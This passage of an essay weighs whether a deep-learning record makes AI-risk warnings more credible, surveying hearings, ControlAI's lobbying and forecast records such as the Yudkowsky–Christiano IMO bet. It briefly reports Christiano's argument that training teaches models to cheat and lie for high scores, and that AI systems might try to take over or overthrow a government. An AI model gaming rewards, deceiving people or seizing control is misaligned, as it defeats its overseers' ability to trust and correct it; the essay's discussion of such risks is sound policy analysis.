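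Clark was a technology journalist before he went to work for AI companies, and he has no more of a deep-learning record than Soares. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor without human help. Being a co-founder of Anthropic seems to give him much of the credibility that a research record would, though critics could dismiss his estimate as a layman's guess.

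The group includes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and specialists in law and policy, as well as people who build neural networks. Ballantyne recommended this kind of collaboration for questions that no single field can answer. This range of expertise makes the paper more trustworthy on politics and economics than a warning by Hinton alone, although the famous members named in headlines are mostly computer scientists.

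### The closest matches to Yudkowsky and Soares

Each of these warnings differs from the book's, and the table shows how far each speaker is from Yudkowsky and Soares on the danger and the remedy.

| Who | Deep-learning record | How likely or how bad | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | Over 95% chance of extinction | A halt to more capable general AI |
| Hinton | Yes | 10% within a decade is "not unreasonable" | Regulation; no superintelligence until scientists and the public agree |
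| Bengio | Yes | About 20% chance of catastrophe (2023) | No superintelligence until scientists and the public agree |
| Amodei | Yes | Agents could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months | Outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | About 50% chance of an AI takeover without significant extra precautions | A slowdown, probably starting now |

Everyone in the table with a deep-learning record makes weaker claims and more modest demands than Yudkowsky and Soares. If Hinton is taken more seriously than they are, his record and his milder message explain this equally well, and more press coverage won't show which is responsible.

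Christiano comes closest to the advocates on the size of the danger. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) republishes three lectures from late 2026 in which he said that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He argued that training rewards models for high scores and increasingly teaches them to cheat and lie to get those scores. He thought an out-of-control group of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

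Rob Wiblin, who hosted Christiano, introduced him by listing his technical and government posts and called him one of the most calibrated people he had ever met. Yudkowsky seldom gets such an introduction from anyone outside his own circle. But Wiblin was sympathetic and had followed Christiano's work for over a decade. When Gates and Burns showed researchers a talk by Christiano in 2022, it came sixth out of eight, so his record doesn't guarantee him a warm reception from people who train networks. He also doesn't go as far as MIRI's remedy, and argues that simply shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

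The October 2025 statement comes closest to the book's remedy, because in it Hinton and Bengio called for a prohibition. Their prohibition is narrower than the book's halt. It would let companies keep building more capable systems as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, whereas the treaty on the book's website would ban training runs far smaller than today's largest. No government imposed even this narrower ban. Within a year both men had put their names to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which made considerably milder recommendations.

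Two of the most eminent people in the field asked for something like a ban and did not get it, so MIRI's failure to win a halt is poor evidence that its spokesmen's careers are the obstacle. The demand may be enough to explain the failure.

Opinion around Bengio has changed since 2023, though his record hardly has. When he signed the call for a six-month pause, many industry leaders opposed it. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were saying that the industry needed to slow down. Amodei said the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. On his account, the behaviour of AI systems changed his mind, and anyone could have pointed to that behaviour. He also has reasons he might not mention, since his company was a small challenger in 2023 and was arguably in the lead by 2026.

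## How policymakers choose whom to hear

No government has imposed the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio called for, but legislators have heard from both men, as well as from people with no deep-learning record. Invitations and meetings are better evidence of whom legislators trust than a politician's assurance that she respects science, because outsiders can observe them. The evidence is still indirect, because a senator may also invite a witness who already agrees with her or one she wants to question under oath.

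### Eight occasions

The table lists eight occasions between 2023 and 2026 when people spoke to legislators or diplomats about AI and its dangers. The second column covers Hinton, Bengio and Amodei, who are famous for their work on deep learning. The third names some of the other speakers.

| When and where | Famous record | Other speakers | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, US Senate subcommittee | None | Sam Altman; Gary Marcus; Christina Montgomery of IBM | Altman and Montgomery worked at AI companies, but not as researchers |
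| July 2023, same subcommittee | Bengio, Amodei | Stuart Russell | Bengio and Russell did research; Amodei ran Anthropic |
| 2023–24, Canadian Commons industry committee | Bengio | Jérémie Harris of Gladstone AI, a safety consultancy | Bengio did research |
| September 2024, US Senate subcommittee | None | William Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, David Evan Harris | Saunders had left OpenAI that February; Mitchell worked at Hugging Face |
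| November 2025 to early 2026, four meetings of the Canadian Commons ethics committee | None | Malo Bourgon of MIRI; Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company; David Krueger; Max Tegmark | Krueger was a computer-science professor |
| 16 September 2026, private briefing for members of the US Congress | Hinton | Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, as announced | Hinton had retired; Cotra had just investigated the Hugging Face attack |
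| 23 September 2026, UN Security Council | Bengio, Amodei | Altman; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Bengio did research; the others ran companies |
| 5 October 2026, New York City Council | None | Jacob Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alex Turner; staff of four AI companies | Coxon had resigned a month earlier |

The table is far from complete, so the proportions in it mean little. It does show that policymakers don't require a famous deep-learning record, since on four of the eight occasions nobody they heard had one. Running an AI company, or having recently left one, was enough. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears in the table, perhaps because nobody invited them or because MIRI prefers to send its chief executive.

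A witness without a deep-learning record can also influence what more powerful witnesses say. According to Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel*, Marcus pointed out at the May 2023 hearing that Altman had talked about jobs but never named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Sixteen months later, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that answer when he opened another hearing.

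In Canada, Bengio and Jérémie Harris both testified during the industry committee's study of a proposed AI law. IT Business' *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon* reports that Harris expected AI as powerful as weapons of mass destruction, possibly within two years. He wanted the law to ban systems that need more than a set amount of computing power, a limit like the one in the treaty on the book's website. Parliament never passed the law, so Bengio's record didn't get him any further than Harris.

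### The value of having been inside

Legislators rarely explain why they chose a witness, but Blumenthal did in September 2024. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records him telling the four witnesses that they had all helped develop AI for Meta, Google or OpenAI, and that "you saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues". He also praised their conscience and conviction. He was therefore judging their trustworthiness as well as their expertise, which he took to be knowledge of how the companies behave.

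His description was generous to Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board and worked on strategy at a Georgetown University research centre. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* quotes her saying that many people inside the companies think their technology could, at worst, lead to "literal human extinction". She was reporting what insiders believed, which requires access to them but no experience training neural networks. Vael Gates's successful talk to machine-learning researchers had also relied largely on reporting what others believed.

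Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, told senators that human-level AI might be only three years away and that nobody knew how to make it safe. He also testified that OpenAI had for long periods left security holes that would have let employees steal its most advanced systems. Hinton, despite his prizes, couldn't have told the senators about those holes because he hadn't worked there, and neither could Yudkowsky or Soares. A legislator who wants to know what happens inside a company has a good reason to prefer a junior employee to any of them, though this reason doesn't apply to whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

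New York's city council seems to have wanted the same kind of witness. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes Coxon as an engineer who was little known until he announced his resignation. He told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which "could end in human extinction". He was much more pessimistic than Hinton, although losing control is a broader outcome than extinction. Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, answered a question about competition with China by saying that misaligned AI might one day be a more powerful adversary.

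The hearing also covered practical proposals, including bills before the council that would require disclosure by AI companies, require outside approval of AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of any fines. Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, also mentions a "kill switch" run by the city. Former employees know better than most professors what would make a whistleblower come forward.

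Policymakers may also invite people they distrust. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while the other three companies sent policy staff. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked them all for a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

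Menin was asking for a number that nobody, including Hinton by his own account, could supply with much confidence. Menin might have replied more politely to a more distinguished witness, but that witness would not have had a better number to give.

### Hinton at the Capitol

Senator Bernie Sanders already supported a ban on superintelligence when he asked Hinton, a Nobel laureate, to brief Congress and help persuade his fellow senators. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported on 4 September that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to impose one. Five days later Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described Sanders's letter inviting senators to a private briefing with "some of the leading experts in the world". The letter cited a resignation post by Coxon, a young engineer, to explain why the matter was urgent.

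Ajeya Cotra was also an announced speaker. Her essay had ranked low with Gates and Burns's machine-learning researchers in 2022, but by 2026 she had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Curi introduced her as one of the attack's independent investigators. An advocate can evidently acquire relevant expertise without a career in deep learning, by closely studying an event that legislators want to understand.

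Hinton told reporters after the briefing that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican. Hinton's record was the same for both parties, so it can't explain the difference in attendance. Republicans may have been avoiding Sanders, one of the most left-wing senators, rather than Hinton. A briefing by Hinton with a Republican host would help show whether that is so.

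Kennedy said afterwards that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species that endangers humanity would be enough to take the danger seriously. If legislators reason as he did, a credibility discount may make little difference to whether they worry. In the earlier example, the habitual source barely changed the legislator's estimate, but that estimate was already far above 1%. The discount would matter more for a drastic measure such as a halt, which a legislator might support if they put the risk at 50% but reject if they put it at 5%. Kennedy didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

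A Republican senator asked the Senate to speed up a bill meant to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, refused the unanimous consent it needed. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) says that Paul was worried about how such rules would affect innovation. It also notes that Hinton spoke at a briefing, not a hearing, so there was no sworn testimony and nobody kept minutes. The public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters, and people who left unconvinced had little reason to speak to them.

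### How ControlAI got its signatures

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of its meetings with legislators. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with the UK Parliament, trained as an economist. She and her colleagues had no contacts in Parliament when they started in late 2024.

Andrea (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that ControlAI approached every UK lawmaker without an introduction. lgonza (2026) and a co-author report that by 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from members of the two Houses at Westminster and the rest from members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They put the signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies that ControlAI approached roughly 1,400.

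About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate for a statement that mentions extinction, but politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more curious or more worried than those who ignore the email. Many signatories also seem not to have needed a meeting. If 48.5% of 160 people signed after being briefed, they account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. lgonza mentions that some politicians signed by email or before their meeting began.

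These figures come from ControlAI itself, and the people who analysed them aren't neutral. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Anyone can check the public list of supporters, but the meetings are harder to check.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, her first account, García Martínez (2025) wrote that she lacked "the authority or perceived credibility" to make the case for extinction risk on her own. If she simply asserted the risk, parliamentarians would ask her to prove it, so she showed them the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, explained who Hinton and Bengio were, and let them read the list of signatories. Some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed.

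Gates is famous for software and philanthropy, so a familiar name can, it seems, impress a politician even if the person hasn't done research on neural networks. When a parliamentarian suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors, García Martínez pointed instead to scientists such as Hinton, who had left Google, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak. Citing company heads helped her show that the concern was serious, and citing these scientists and employees let her answer the suspicion of self-interest.

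The statement ControlAI asks politicians to sign also relies on other people's authority. It opens with the warning from "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies", then says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The signatures show that someone without a technical record can win support for regulation by citing people who have one. Such regulation is much milder than the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, so the British politicians who signed would not necessarily support a halt.

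García Martínez also quotes Yudkowsky, but only to her fellow campaigners. She recommends his essay on why explanations fail when a speaker assumes the audience knows more than it does. When she meets parliamentarians, she relies on Hinton's and Bengio's names.

ControlAI could test whether the names make the difference by randomly choosing which politicians see the list at the start of a meeting and which see it only at the end, after telling the campaigner whether they are inclined to sign. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) counts 126 introductory briefings given directly to parliamentarians. Dividing these into two equal groups would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 24 percentage points, such as 50% inclined to sign in one group and 26% in the other. Detecting a smaller effect would require more meetings or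 several countries.

Without such a test, the only evidence is her experience, some of which suggests that credentials were not the deciding factor. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign, and a later figure was about one in two. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, but her qualifications had hardly changed in the meantime. She writes that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and made it feel safer to sign. A backbencher deciding whether to sign may give more weight to a trusted colleague's signature than to a scientist's.

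Asking politicians or their staff what persuades them might not produce a reliable answer. Several staffers and MPs told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians did. People who work in Parliament misjudged what their colleagues would sign, so they may also misjudge how much a speaker's credentials affect them.

ControlAI's work in Canada is led by Samuel Buteau, whom it describes as an AI researcher with more than ten years' experience who worked with Bengio on safety at Mila. lgonza reports that the sole staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or roughly 11 a month. In Britain, about three people held a combined ten meetings a month.

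Buteau's background may have helped, but he also started later, with a tested pitch and British supporters he could point to. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed people at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, or around eight offices per person each month. That rate is not far below the Canadian one, although many of the Americans briefed were aides rather than elected members.

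### MIRI and the book

MIRI does some work in Washington, within US legal limits on lobbying by charities. There is usually no public record of conversations in congressional offices or of how officials react to papers like those from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. An official might use an idea about monitoring computing power without naming its source.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) records that Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, appeared before the Commons ethics committee on 26 November 2025. When the discussion turned to international talks, he said that he would defer to experts in diplomacy about the best forum, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Levy and Varley recommend that people speaking outside their field defer in this way. García Martínez also thinks it builds trust, and writes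 that if she were an MP, she would want to work with someone who admits the limits of their expertise.

The witnesses at the committee's next meeting included Leahy and Alfour of Conjecture. The MP Luc Thériault called their presentations "quite compelling", then asked about the objection that such talk is alarmist because superintelligence is a long way off (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). He raised a doubt about timing, not about the witnesses' qualifications. This is one polite exchange, but it resembles most reviews of the book in this respect.

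Andrea says that ControlAI's work led to the Canadian hearings. The witnesses included Bourgon, Leahy, Tegmark, Krueger and two people from ControlAI. People can ask a Canadian committee to hear them, so a witness list partly reflects who asked. Several of these witnesses also hold similar views and know one another, so a committee that hears from all of them hears fewer independent opinions than witnesses.

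Clear cases of a legislator citing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are hard to find. Press accounts of Hinton's briefing and the New York hearing attribute politicians' alarm to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a popular video in which Sanders discusses superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, the founder of a research nonprofit. Like Coxon, Ladish can present himself as a former AI company employee, since he was a security engineer at Anthropic.

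However, opponents have used the book's message for political purposes. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and other industry figures blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about the book. Political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also apply the word "doomers" to people concerned with AI safety in general, and accuse them of holding back American progress. A record in deep learning offers little protection against this label, because the label refers to a person's outlook and supposed motives.

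The table compares what some of the speakers and campaigns obtained.

| Who | Record | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Famous, retired from research | A private briefing, attended almost entirely by one party |
| Bengio and Amodei | Famous | Speeches to the UN Security Council |
| Coxon | Recent, but not famous | A mention in a senator's letter; testimony in New York |
| ControlAI | Mostly borrowed from others | More than 160 UK meetings, 125 signatures, an amendment and a bill |
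| Bourgon, for MIRI | Not known for neural-network research | Testimony to Canadian MPs |

ControlAI has the most documented results, probably because it asked so many people for something specific. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Parliament hadn't considered it by early May. Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. Any backbencher may propose one, so the bill is evidence of Sobel's support but little evidence of the government's.

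### Party, voters, industry and events

Governments hear far more from the AI industry than from its critics. lgonza and a co-author used official registers to count UK ministers' meetings about AI from late 2024 to late 2025, and found 530 with the industry and about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have no occasion to weigh the credentials of advocates they never meet. The imbalance doesn't show that they had judged ControlAI's staff unqualified, though, because companies can offer jobs and investment, and ControlAI had deliberately concentrated on backbenchers.

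Voters have some influence too. Andrea reports that 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used ControlAI's website to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages. The direct effect on the British campaign seems small, since lgonza attributes only about 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails, but the emails may have made other MPs more willing to accept a meeting. Industry can also apply pressure at elections. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million against American politicians who resist expanded AI development.

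In García Martínez's experience, party matters much less than it did at Hinton's briefing. She had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but found that meetings depended more on whether a politician had a background in computer science, had worked on problems such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. The contrast might reflect a difference between the countries, or between a private meeting with a campaigner and an event hosted by a prominent left-wing senator. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy says that in the United States, money from rival camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

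The Hugging Face attack influenced American politicians who hadn't gone to hear Hinton. SBS reports that it revived talks about AI legislation between leading members of both parties, including the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz. Cruz said he hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks, though he wasn't sure the parties would agree. A Republican and a Democrat in the House also responded to the attack by proposing to require developers to keep the ability to shut down powerful models. Unlike anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction, the attack gave them a specific failure to legislate about.

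### The Security Council and the White House

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council heard from some of the best-placed speakers available. Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could threaten "humanity as a whole", and Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Altman said people could lose control of the future to AI but also cautioned against "doomerism".

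The speakers didn't agree about everything. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio urged governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, arguing that the race results from choices the companies make. Two heads of those companies spoke at the same session. A diplomat who wanted to defer to the experts would have had to decide whom to believe about whether a slowdown was possible, and a speaker's record in deep learning wouldn't have settled that.

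The day before the Security Council speeches, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. By then, Amodei's call for a slower pace had been public for ten days, and Hinton had given his briefing at the Capitol six days earlier. Trump said that the United States was well ahead of China, that he intended to keep it there, and that he wouldn't stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He added that his administration would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

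KSAT reports that Trump has also dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and that the agreement he signed with companies in late September consists of voluntary steps and largely leaves them to police themselves. The warnings may have contributed to the agreement, or the companies may have wanted to head off stricter rules. Either way, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei had the attention of the world's press but didn't get binding limits from the US government.

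Calling the fears a hoax attacks the honesty of the people who express them, and decades of research on neural networks don't prove that someone is honest. Trump's other reasons concern economic growth and China. A president who refuses to slow down because China might not do the same would learn little that he needs from another expert on neural networks. He would need evidence that each country could detect cheating by the other, which much of the work by MIRI's Technical Governance Team addresses.

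## Whether a technical record has gone with better forecasts

Legislators had to choose their witnesses without knowing whose predictions would come true, but by 2026 they could check a few of those predictions. If working on neural networks makes someone better at predicting how AI will develop, people with a deep-learning record should have made more accurate forecasts than Yudkowsky. If they haven't, it is harder to argue that his warnings deserve less weight because he lacks that record.

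A forecast can be checked only if it has a date and a clear standard for being right. Few of the famous statements about AI have both, so there is less to check than the arguments over people's records suggest.

### What Yudkowsky wrote in 2008

Yudkowsky's critics and defenders both cite what he wrote about neural networks in 2008, and both tend to get it slightly wrong. The main text is "Logical or Connectionist AI?", which he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias that November. In it, he attacked the idea that logic-based systems and neural networks were the only possible kinds of AI.

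He believed that symbolic AI programs would not produce general intelligence, "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He said this opinion came from his own theory of intelligence, and that the many failed programs of the past proved nothing either way.

He was less clear about neural networks. He explained backpropagation, the method for working out how much each number in a network contributes to its errors, and said that it works well on a wide class of problems. He thought it involved deeper mathematics than symbolic AI did. He also pointed out that neural networks had gone thirty years without producing real AI, though he said that this alone supported no conclusion. He complained that people still marketed them as a revolution. In the comments he wrote more bluntly that "I'm no fan of neurons".

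In a companion post, *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky questioned whether neural networks' resemblance to the brain had justified high hopes for them. He said they resemble it about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He suggested that brains might work well because evolution had spent so long improving them, and that neurons might just be the material that happened to be available. He also mocked an imaginary entrepreneur who counts the signals in a human brain, buys a computer that does as many operations per second, and expects intelligence to emerge.

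Bouchard's original claim that he favoured symbolic AI, which she later withdrew, doesn't fit these posts. But some of his defenders say that he was only rejecting a bad argument, or that he objected to neural networks mainly because nobody can see how they work. The first defence leaves out the remark about neurons. The second doesn't fit "Logical or Connectionist AI?", where he called a neural network *more* analysable than a symbolic system, because more of the thinking happens inside the machine, where he could look at it. (He did complain elsewhere about people who admired networks for being mysterious.)

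Yudkowsky gave no probability or date, so strictly speaking he made no forecast that could fail. Still, a reader who relied on him in 2008 for the likely source of powerful AI would not have looked at neural networks. Collier, who criticises him harshly on other points, notes that he has since admitted his scepticism about neural networks was a mistake.

Hinton is the best example of technical work going with foresight. He worked on neural networks for decades, through long periods when most of the field thought them a dead end, and he was right. But other researchers were just as devoted to methods that led nowhere, and journalists don't ask them about the future. Some of Hinton's apparent foresight may be a selection effect.

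Yudkowsky claims little skill at predicting what AI will be able to do before it reaches general intelligence. In a conversation published in 2021, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, asked whether he had made any such predictions between 2008 and 2015. Yudkowsky said that nothing came to mind, and that on his view of the future he wasn't supposed to know such things. He credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of what the GPT language models would achieve. Amodei had been building those models, so this is a point in favour of hands-on experience.

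### A gold medal in mathematics

Yudkowsky once gave a probability for an event with a deadline, and so did Paul Christiano, who has a technical record in deep learning. In November 2021 they argued about whether AI would soon be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

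Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the probability that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The AI would have to follow the time limits and most of the other rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", and Christiano took this as 16% when Yudkowsky did not raise it. The Grand Challenge also required builders to publish their system before the contest began. Yudkowsky thought this was a silly obstacle and stood by his number for the technical ability existing by the end of 2025.

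That left some doubt about the deadline. Christiano explained on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, that both men had mentioned the end of 2025 early in their conversation. He wanted the more precise version, which required the AI to be built before the contest, to decide the matter.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google announced its own gold within days. One commenter under Christiano's post doubted that OpenAI's result met the exact terms, but the market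 resolved to yes and, according to another commenter, Christiano confirmed it.

Yudkowsky therefore did better than Christiano, who helped invent the technique behind ChatGPT. Neither did very well, though, because both thought it more likely than not that no AI would win. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for an event that happens is the square of the gap between 100% and the probability given, so lower scores are better. Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71 and Christiano's 8% scores 0.85. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

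Christiano had said in advance how much the result should matter. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's, because he had given the event twice the probability (16% to 8%). A listener who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky two-thirds of her trust. If no AI won, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only about 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%. One commenter thought doubling was far too much and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to hardly update at all, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question.

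He also expected a gold medal to change his own mind about AI, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% and of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change would move him towards a view Yudkowsky has long held. But he called the disagreement mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Christiano did better on the post's second forecast. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and he set a rule for identifying that problem. In 2025 OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems but failed on the last, which was the hardest by his rule. A Google system had solved the last problem in 2024, but his rule picked the third that year, which the system did not solve. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this forecast.

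Other people made better forecasts than both men. One person commented under Christiano's post that they had just bet the play-money market down from 58% to 40%. A market that one bet can move by 18 points is weak evidence of a consensus, but its traders were still closer than either expert. Another commenter, who had helped select problems for a similar contest, explained that several types of olympiad problem are much easier for a machine than for a teenager, so an AI might narrowly win gold without being brilliant. Knowledge of olympiads was probably more useful here than knowledge of neural networks. A third commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%. If so, recent technical work did go with a better forecast, but nobody seems to have surveyed them.

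Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even this much to disagree about. Christiano wrote that they had looked for things Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make surprising predictions, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky replied with events he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he couldn't see how Yudkowsky would win before 2045 unless the world had ended, in which case Yudkowsky couldn't collect.

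### Hinton on radiologists and LeCun on language models

Hinton's best-known failed forecast came at a 2016 conference in Toronto, where he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still hire and train radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

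Software has become very good at finding many kinds of abnormality in scans, so the part of Hinton's forecast that drew on his own expertise was closer to the truth. His advice about training radiologists depended on the rest of their work, the law, and how hospitals buy software, and he was not an expert on any of these. The mistake is a fairly pure example of epistemic trespassing, or making judgments outside one's expertise, and his estimates of extinction risk could be wrong for the same reason.

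LeCun made his mistakes inside his own field, and in the opposite direction. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no system trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because nobody bothers to write down something so obvious. Within about a year, ChatGPT was answering questions of this kind correctly. LeCun can reply that a right answer doesn't prove that the model understands tables, but then it is hard to say what he had predicted.

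In early 2023 he gave a mathematical argument that models like ChatGPT could never be reliable. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model can't correct the error later. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

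The arithmetic in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors is sound, but its assumptions were doubtful even then, since a writer who makes a mistake can notice it and go back. Later models learned to do this at length before giving an answer. A model whose errors accumulated as LeCun described would have had almost no chance of writing five correct olympiad proofs in a row. Whether he is right in his wider belief that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence is still open.

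Hinton expected too much of AI too soon and LeCun expected too little, so Turing Award winners can evidently be overconfident about their own field. But these are only a few quotations, and people remember them because the predictions were wrong. Anyone could draw up a similar list for Yudkowsky, beginning with the nanotechnology claim Shariatmadari raised in his review. To compare kinds of forecaster fairly, we need many people to answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers.

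### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a comparison with 169 people from June to October 2022. Just over half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were *superforecasters*, generalists who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. Together they answered 172 questions.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of these questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including four on AI. Three of those four concern scores on the standard language-model tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

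| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so more badly. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this overstates the evidence because the questions weren't independent. AI improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who foresaw this would have done better on all four. The weight of the evidence is probably much closer to that of a single question.

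On the IMO question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% was almost the same as Christiano's 8%. Yudkowsky's 16%, made several months earlier, was about twice as high as either and seven times the superforecasters' figure. This is only one question, but his lack of experimental work doesn't seem to have made his forecast worse.

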